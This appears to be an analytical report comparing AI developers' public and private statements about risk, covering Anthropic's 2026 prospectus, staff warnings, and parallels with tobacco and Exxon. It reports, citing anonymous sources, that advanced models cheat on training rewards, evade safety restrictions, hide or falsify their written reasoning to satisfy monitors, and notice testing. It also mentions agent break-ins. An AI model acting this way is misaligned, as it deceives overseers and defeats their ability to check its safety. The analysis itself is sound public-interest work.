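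He is right about the passive voice. "Concerns have been raised" lets Anthropic report a fear without admitting that it shares it, although Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Investors could easily look up that estimate, so leaving it out probably deceived nobody. But a chief executive who holds that view would not naturally describe the risk as a concern that people have raised.

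Mowshowitz's complaint about alignment is less convincing. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and increasingly do the research meant to keep them safe. In the September draft, Anthropic also admitted that models noticing they are being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A reader who understood these passages would not think alignment was routine. The passages are dry, but securities lawyers write that way about any subject.

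The prospectus's mild wording about extinction weakens the theory that Anthropic uses fear of it to attract investors. If its executives believed that such talk raised the share price, the prospectus would have been the natural place for it. Instead, Anthropic opened by calling AI one of the most consequential technologies in human history and predicting that it would transform the economy more than industrialisation or electricity had. These claims about AI's power were stronger than anything the prospectus said about extinction. A sceptic could answer that investors had already heard Amodei's warnings, so the prospectus did not need to repeat them. The Associated Press also observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point.

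Anthropic's plans are harder to reconcile with its public promises than its descriptions of risk are. When the shares were listed on 19 November, Amodei wrote that the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz, however, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

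Both statements could be sincere, but they would conflict if a rival came close to self-improving AI while Anthropic still had doubts about its own safety. Amodei's message implies that the company would wait, and the prospectus warns shareholders that waiting could be ruinous.

Other shareholders could not force Anthropic's seven co-founders to keep or break Amodei's promise. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

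### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

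Outsiders cannot check Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private, but his departure is evidence that he believes the danger is real. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested, or become his to keep. If so, he gave up money just before the largest share offering in history, when someone who did not believe in the danger would have had a strong reason to stay a little longer.

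The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. The State of AI quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so he was not acting on a grudge against a former employer, and publicly admitting that the company had no plan was unlikely to help its sales.

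Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% starts about as high as that of Hubinger, who is in charge of alignment, although Amodei sets no deadline and has sometimes included outcomes short of extinction. If Amodei were softening his views for the public, one would expect his estimate to be lower than Hubinger's. Coxon's complaint fits the prospectus better than it fits Amodei, and it may also fit executives who have never given a number.

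Hubinger's figure is close to outsiders' estimates. Fortune (2026) discusses the resignation alongside a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The survey's question was not limited to the next decade, so Hubinger is more pessimistic, but most of the respondents held no Anthropic shares.

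Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Seven months earlier, it had removed the unconditional promise to pause from that policy.

### What unnamed employees told Axios

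*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing. It reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

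The sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning so that a monitor can spot dangerous plans, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the monitor. Both problems would make it harder for a developer to know whether a model was safe, as Anthropic had warned investors.

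Anthropic had mostly told investors that its models could outpace its safeguards. Some of Axios's sources described models that were already difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. If they meant Anthropic's models, and if the company knew this before it sold its shares, a shareholder's lawyer would want to know why the prospectus described the problem as only a possibility. But the sources are anonymous, and they include people at two companies and people outside both.

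They also disagree with Coxon about executives. He thinks leaders are frightened in private and hide it, while several of the employees who spoke to Axios think their executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Some also fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety. Both accounts may be true of different people, but in either case the executives' public statements understate what the researchers believe.

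Anthropic's spokesperson did not deny that the hardest safety work lay ahead. The spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down "even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### What keeps employees quiet, and who speaks

Staff at AI developers have not always been free to say such things. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

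One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, believing he would lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep it, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is one of the clearest costly signals in the industry's history.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked developers to stop punishing criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. California's SB 53 has since given legal protection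 to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. Hubinger's post suggests that by 2026 Anthropic's staff could speak quite bluntly and keep their jobs, at least if they did not reveal confidential details.

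Share ownership may restrain what employees say more than any contract does. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and that the co-founders must wait up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. So for months, most of an employee's wealth may depend on a share price that their own warning could lower. This makes a warning more credible, because it goes against the employee's financial interest, and it makes silence weaker evidence that employees see little risk.

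This argument assumes that warnings lower the share price, whereas critics who call the warnings hype think they raise it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), whose journalists had spoken with dozens of insiders over several months, calls it reckless to ignore them but concedes that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise".

We also can't tell how common the fears are. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If 2% of them thought its unreleased models were too dangerous to release, those 106 people would be more than enough to supply every source in Axios's November report. Axios might have published the same article if 60% thought so.

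Employees who talk to journalists are not a random sample. Frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones, and Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI. Both factors lead interviews to exaggerate how alarmed a typical expert would be. Other factors lead them to understate it, because some of the most frightened researchers never join a frontier developer, some leave, and some keep quiet because of their shares or their colleagues. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by an outsider who published the response rate, would be far more informative than another two dozen interviews.

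### How the shares traded

Anthropic first expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78. It raised the price to $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. The next morning the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above that price, then fell to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

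Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had sought a valuation of $2 trillion in September. The company settled for $1.5 trillion, which could suggest that fear repels investors, while the 34% rise could suggest that it attracts them. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings.

Economists measure how news affects a share price by comparing the price just before and just after investors learn it. That comparison can't be made for Reuters's description of the draft in September or the publication of the prospectus in October, because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on an exchange. When trading began, the risk factors had been public for weeks and Amodei's warnings for years. The price rose from $83 to $111.50 overnight, with hardly any new information about danger. The rise mainly shows that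 the banks had set the price below what many buyers would pay, which is common in popular share offerings.

The fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion has too many possible causes to isolate the effect of the warnings. In the intervening weeks investors had grown nervous about the debt behind new data centres, the Democrats had won the midterm elections and might restrict AI, and Jensen Huang had unexpectedly left Nvidia. Anthropic had also reported a $567 million operating loss for the third quarter, after a profit in the second. Analysts disagreed about the company's value, with Morningstar putting a fair price at $92 a share and Melius Research expecting the shares to reach $155 within two years. If the warnings moved the price by $5 either way, nobody could detect it amid so much disagreement.

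Investors also have a reason to ignore the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose that $100 in the shares would grow to $120 if humanity survives, and $100 in a safe bond would grow to $105. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction should expect $108 from the shares and $94.50 from the bond. Extinction would make both worthless, so the risk lowers both expected values by the same proportion and the shares remain the better investment. An investor could therefore believe all the statements about extinction in the prospectus and still buy the shares.

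Lesser dangers do matter to investors, because a serious accident or a government ban would hurt Anthropic's shareholders far more than the owners of unrelated businesses. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow.

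## The cases compared with one another and with tobacco and oil

Most of what outsiders know about AI developers' private views comes from a few lawsuits, leaks and conversations with employees. Researchers who study the tobacco and oil industries have had much better records, so they could compare what companies said in private with what they told the public and with what later happened.

### What the cigarette makers planned in 1953

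In mid-December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared their industry might not survive, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. PBS dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives the 14th.

The executives had come to meet John Hill, a founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes a memo from his firm that proposes an "entirely 'pro-cigarettes'" campaign. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which kept insisting that nobody had proved smoking caused disease.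 In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, the medical historian Allan Brandt (2012) writes that the campaign created a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial tie to the industry.

In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading tobacco companies had broken racketeering law by misleading the public for years about smoking. CNN Money (2006) reports that she traced their conspiracy back to the Plaza meeting.

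Researchers waited decades for the evidence. In written testimony for the trial before Kessler, Brandt recalled that when he visited the industry's Tobacco Institute in 1986 to ask for historical material, an employee told him its files were closed to outsiders. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower leaked a few thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a set to the university's library, and the company sued to have it removed but lost. By then, state governments were suing the industry over the cost of treating smokers, and the 1998 settlements forced companies to publish the documents they had produced for those cases. The UCSF Library started its archive with 40 million pages.

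Even that archive is incomplete, because tobacco companies still withhold some key documents by claiming legal privilege or confidentiality, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*.

A 1989 planning document in the archive, written for a large British tobacco company, shows that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. They promoted the agreements to head off binding rules and gain access to governments, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary and might serve the same purpose, but nobody has published a planning document that shows what the signatories wanted from it.

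The tobacco companies would have been easier to defend without the internal records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*, Brandt conceded in court that some prominent researchers were still reluctant to blame smoking for cancer after a Surgeon General's report did so in 1959. An executive who mentioned those sceptics was telling the truth, but the internal memos show that his industry was also working to exaggerate the disagreement.

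### Exxon's forecasts and the temperatures that followed

In 2015 journalists revealed that scientists at the oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked whether the company's forecasts had come true.

The researchers collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a usable temperature forecast. Some gave several scenarios for future carbon dioxide levels, so there were 16 projections to test. Twelve of the projections came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves, and the other four came from outside research that they had relayed.

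The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019 or the end of the forecast. The first test used warming per decade. The second used warming relative to the change in greenhouse gases, so that a good climate model would not fail because its users had misjudged how much fuel people would burn. A projection passed if its difference from the observed warming was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. When the researchers counted each graph or table once instead of every scenario, 10 of 12 passed the first test and nine passed the second. They therefore report that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method.

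On average, ExxonMobil's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government models from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than predicting no warming. If temperatures rose by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of 0.15°C would score about 75%, because its error is a quarter of the error from predicting no change. ExxonMobil's own models averaged 72% on warming per decade, and the independent models averaged 69%.

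The company's executives told the public something different. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, which suggests its public doubts were a deliberate strategy.

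Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they were not neutral, but other researchers can check their arithmetic. Their evidence that Exxon kept its forecasts secret is weaker than their evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and all seven internal memos containing forecasts date from 1985 or earlier, well before most of the public denials. According to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, ExxonMobil replied that its understanding of the climate had developed along with that of other scientists. That is close to what Supran and colleagues found, but it does not explain why the company's executives sounded so much less certain than its scientists.

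### What researchers lack for AI

The private records available on AI are tiny by comparison. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced hundreds of pages of emails, texts and notes, mostly about a quarrel over control of the company. Such a small archive can prove that people discussed a danger, but it can't rule out discussions that never became public. If managers mentioned a risk in 20 messages and a random 1% of the company's messages became public, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 20 was among them. Lawyers and leakers don't choose at random, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

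Researchers studying Exxon also knew the outcome, because thermometers had recorded four decades of warming. Doctors had likewise counted the deaths from lung cancer, which was almost unknown in 1900 and killed about 4,000 Americans a year by 1935. There is no such record for the warnings of human extinction. Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 25%, and if he is right, humanity will still most likely survive. Survival would therefore not prove him wrong, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to assess his estimate.

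Independent scientists could build climate models without Exxon's help, so Supran and his colleagues could judge Exxon's models against independent ones. But outside researchers usually cannot study the most capable AI models until a developer gives them access.

An Exxon-style study would be possible for nearer-term dangers. A developer's staff must have some expectation of how often a chatbot's safeguards will fail or an agent will exceed its instructions. Researchers could compare those expectations with later usage records and with what the company was telling customers at the time, though the developers hold the records of both the expectations and the usage.

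Such a study would probably not find the same kind of gap that Supran and his colleagues found, because oil and tobacco executives publicly doubted the main danger of their products, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly affirmed the gravest danger of theirs. It remains unclear whether the heads of the AI companies believe in that danger as strongly as they say, or more strongly, as the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon claims.

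### The tobacco strategy in reverse

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. Cigarette makers answered evidence of present harm by asking for more research, while AI executives, he writes, draw attention to possible future catastrophes. He observes that even the nuclear energy industry, which has real catastrophes to worry about, has always played them down. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making.

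His main evidence is the order of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it, and Musk founded xAI the same year. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had agreed to in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

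These events are compatible with Kayser-Bril's theory, but they don't show that the warnings caused the weakening. OpenAI was already asking Brussels for lighter rules in September 2022, using the ordinary reassurance that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. Kayser-Bril has no documents comparable to the Hill & Knowlton memos. He raises the possibility of a secret meeting in 2023 but thinks it more likely that the executives simply saw how powerful the story was.

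The reversed strategy is also riskier for a company than the original. A cigarette maker who said the evidence was weak gave lawmakers a reason to do nothing, the outcome he wanted. An AI executive who warns of extinction gains only if lawmakers neglect present harms or write rules that spare his current products, as Altman's licensing proposal would have done. California's legislators instead passed SB 1047 over OpenAI's opposition. The Zurich survey experiments also found no sign that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms.

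The tobacco industry's original strategy of disputing the evidence is easier to find in lawsuits over harm to users. Kayser-Bril mentions that in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Meta's leaders have not warned of extinction, so the company disputed a present harm without using a distant danger as a distraction.

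### The airlines' rule against mentioning safety

Some marketing experts would say that AI companies have made a mistake by talking about danger at all. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that a company that keeps promising safety reminds its customers of danger. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements. But Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino quotes an aviation security expert who says the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

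Gioino thinks that Anthropic is repeating Pan Am's error. She cites one of its television advertisements, which showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had taken it for satire. She also cites polls showing that the public has become more hostile to AI. Amodei denies that warnings are to blame and says the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

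The polls can't settle that disagreement, because people have heard the warnings while also watching chatbots appear in schools and offices. Pan Am is a poor test too, because a bombing would have frightened its passengers whatever its advertisements had said. But airlines have avoided talking about danger for most of a century while competing hard for customers, which is decent evidence that such talk doesn't help sell tickets.

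Airlines could leave safety out of their advertisements without leaving passengers uninformed, because the law required a safety briefing on every flight. AI companies have few comparable duties to their users. If they also left safety out of what they tell the public, the public would lose one of its few sources of information.

Kayser-Bril calls talk of danger the industry's most successful strategy, and Gioino calls it a trap, but he is writing mostly about lawmakers and she mostly about consumers. She accepts that business customers and investors see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence. If she is right about consumers, a public warning harms the company that issues it and is therefore a little more than cheap talk. But she also says that Anthropic's warnings make the whole industry look unsafe. Anthropic's competitors would then share the harm, and a company known for caution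 might suffer less than they do.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Companies that warn prominently about AI are easy to notice, so they may give a false impression of how businesses in general talk about it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at MIT's FutureTech group, examined the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. It recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged in 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no remedy.

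Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin from 54 to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each smaller company in their sample nine times, since it represented nine companies of its size.

Companies mentioned some dangers much more often than others.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
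|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Users' overreliance on AI and unsafe use | 6% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals | 2% |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% |

Thirteen of the 100 companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI. Of these 13, eleven (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged the risk of misalignment. One more company would have raised the misalignment figure to 23%, still far below the figure for discrimination.

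A separate panel of 272 experts had rated the likely severity of harm from each risk by 2030. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered severe than the others. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect harm to everyone else. That would explain why so many mention cyberattacks, which the experts also rated as severe and which can cost a company a great deal. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar pattern, describing nearly every danger in terms of damage to Anthropic.

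Only two of these 13 developers mentioned misalignment, which suggests that fear of runaway AI is not the industry's standard sales pitch. However, the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers best known for warnings, because they had no listed shares when it was drawn in December 2025. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before that summer's agent incidents, so some companies may have more to say now.

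Acknowledging a risk is also different from believing in it. A company may manage a risk carefully without mentioning it, or copy a sentence about it from a competitor's report. The researchers invited 178 companies to correct the record, and only 16 responded. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

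Experience with climate change suggests that compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour as well as inform the public. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European ones after Britain made them report emissions in their annual reports.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Known inside | Made public | What prompted disclosure | Cost to the speaker | Outside check | Result |
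|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early texts on extinction | DeepMind's Legg by 2011, Altman by February 2015 | The same dates | The speakers' own choice | Little | Founders' emails from Musk's lawsuit | OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously and sometimes played it down |
| GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview | By February 2019 and February 2026 | February 2019 and April 2026 | The developers' choice, though the press reported on Mythos first | No lost sales for GPT-2, uncertain for Mythos | Replications of GPT-2, British government tests of Mythos | No strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse; tests confirmed Mythos's skill |
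| 2023 extinction statement | Years earlier | May 2023 | A non-profit's campaign | Almost none | Lobbying records and letters on SB 1047 | Signatories split over a binding law |
| Harm to chatbot users | Meta by January 2024, OpenAI before August 2025 | August 2025 | Reporters and lawsuits, plus OpenAI's own test report | Lawyers quote admissions in court | Court documents and chat logs | Meta took at least 19 months; OpenAI's lag is unknown |
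| Lost jobs | No internal record | March and May 2025 | Amodei's own choice | Little | Payroll and unemployment figures | Code forecast came true too late; jobs forecast runs to May 2030 |
| AI agent incidents | May to August 2026 | July to September 2026 | Mostly victims, reporters and a prime minister | Embarrassment and official inquiries | Victims' logs, METR and Redwood | Lags from one day to about seven weeks |
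| Calls to slow down | Altman wrote of self-improving AI in 2015 | June to November 2026 | The developers' choice, partly after the Hugging Face breach | Paused training, a shelved model, a six-week delay | Evaluators with partial access | Real sacrifices, but no general halt |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Before the September 2026 draft | October 2026 | Securities law | Liability for misleading investors | Employees' accounts, and courts if investors sue | Same dangers as Amodei's warnings, milder on extinction |

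Developers usually chose when to warn about more powerful future systems, but outsiders forced most disclosures of harm that had already happened. Anthropic is an exception, because it was the first to disclose its own agents' break-ins. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it volunteered GPT-4o's test scores and told Australia about the Medicare breach.

Part of this pattern would appear even if every developer were equally candid about everything. Outsiders can discover a breach or a transcript and demand an explanation, but a developer's private fears about a future catastrophe leave fewer traces for a reporter to find.

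Executives had little to lose by making the most alarming statements, such as signing the extinction statement or forecasting mass unemployment. But Anthropic was milder about extinction in its prospectus, where investors could sue over its words. Most of the companies' actions that required a substantial sacrifice came after an accident. The main exception was Anthropic's six-week training delay.

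Where their statements can be checked against later evidence, developers tended to overestimate how soon their models would change the world and to overstate how well they controlled them. OpenAI expected misuse of GPT-2 that nobody has documented, and Amodei's predicted date for AI writing nearly all code was much too early. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach credited its own monitoring with more than it had done. Mythos Preview is the clearest counterexample, since independent testers found that it could do much of what Anthropic had said it could.

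Of the eight cases, harm to chatbot users most resembles tobacco. In both, staff were worried, companies reassured the public, and documents emerged through lawsuits. Outside testers have learned a good deal about what AI models can do, but lawsuits have been the main way to obtain managers' messages. How a case ends therefore matters to the public as well as to the families who bring it. The 1998 tobacco settlements required companies to publish their files, but no comparable archive opened when Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with five families in January 2026.
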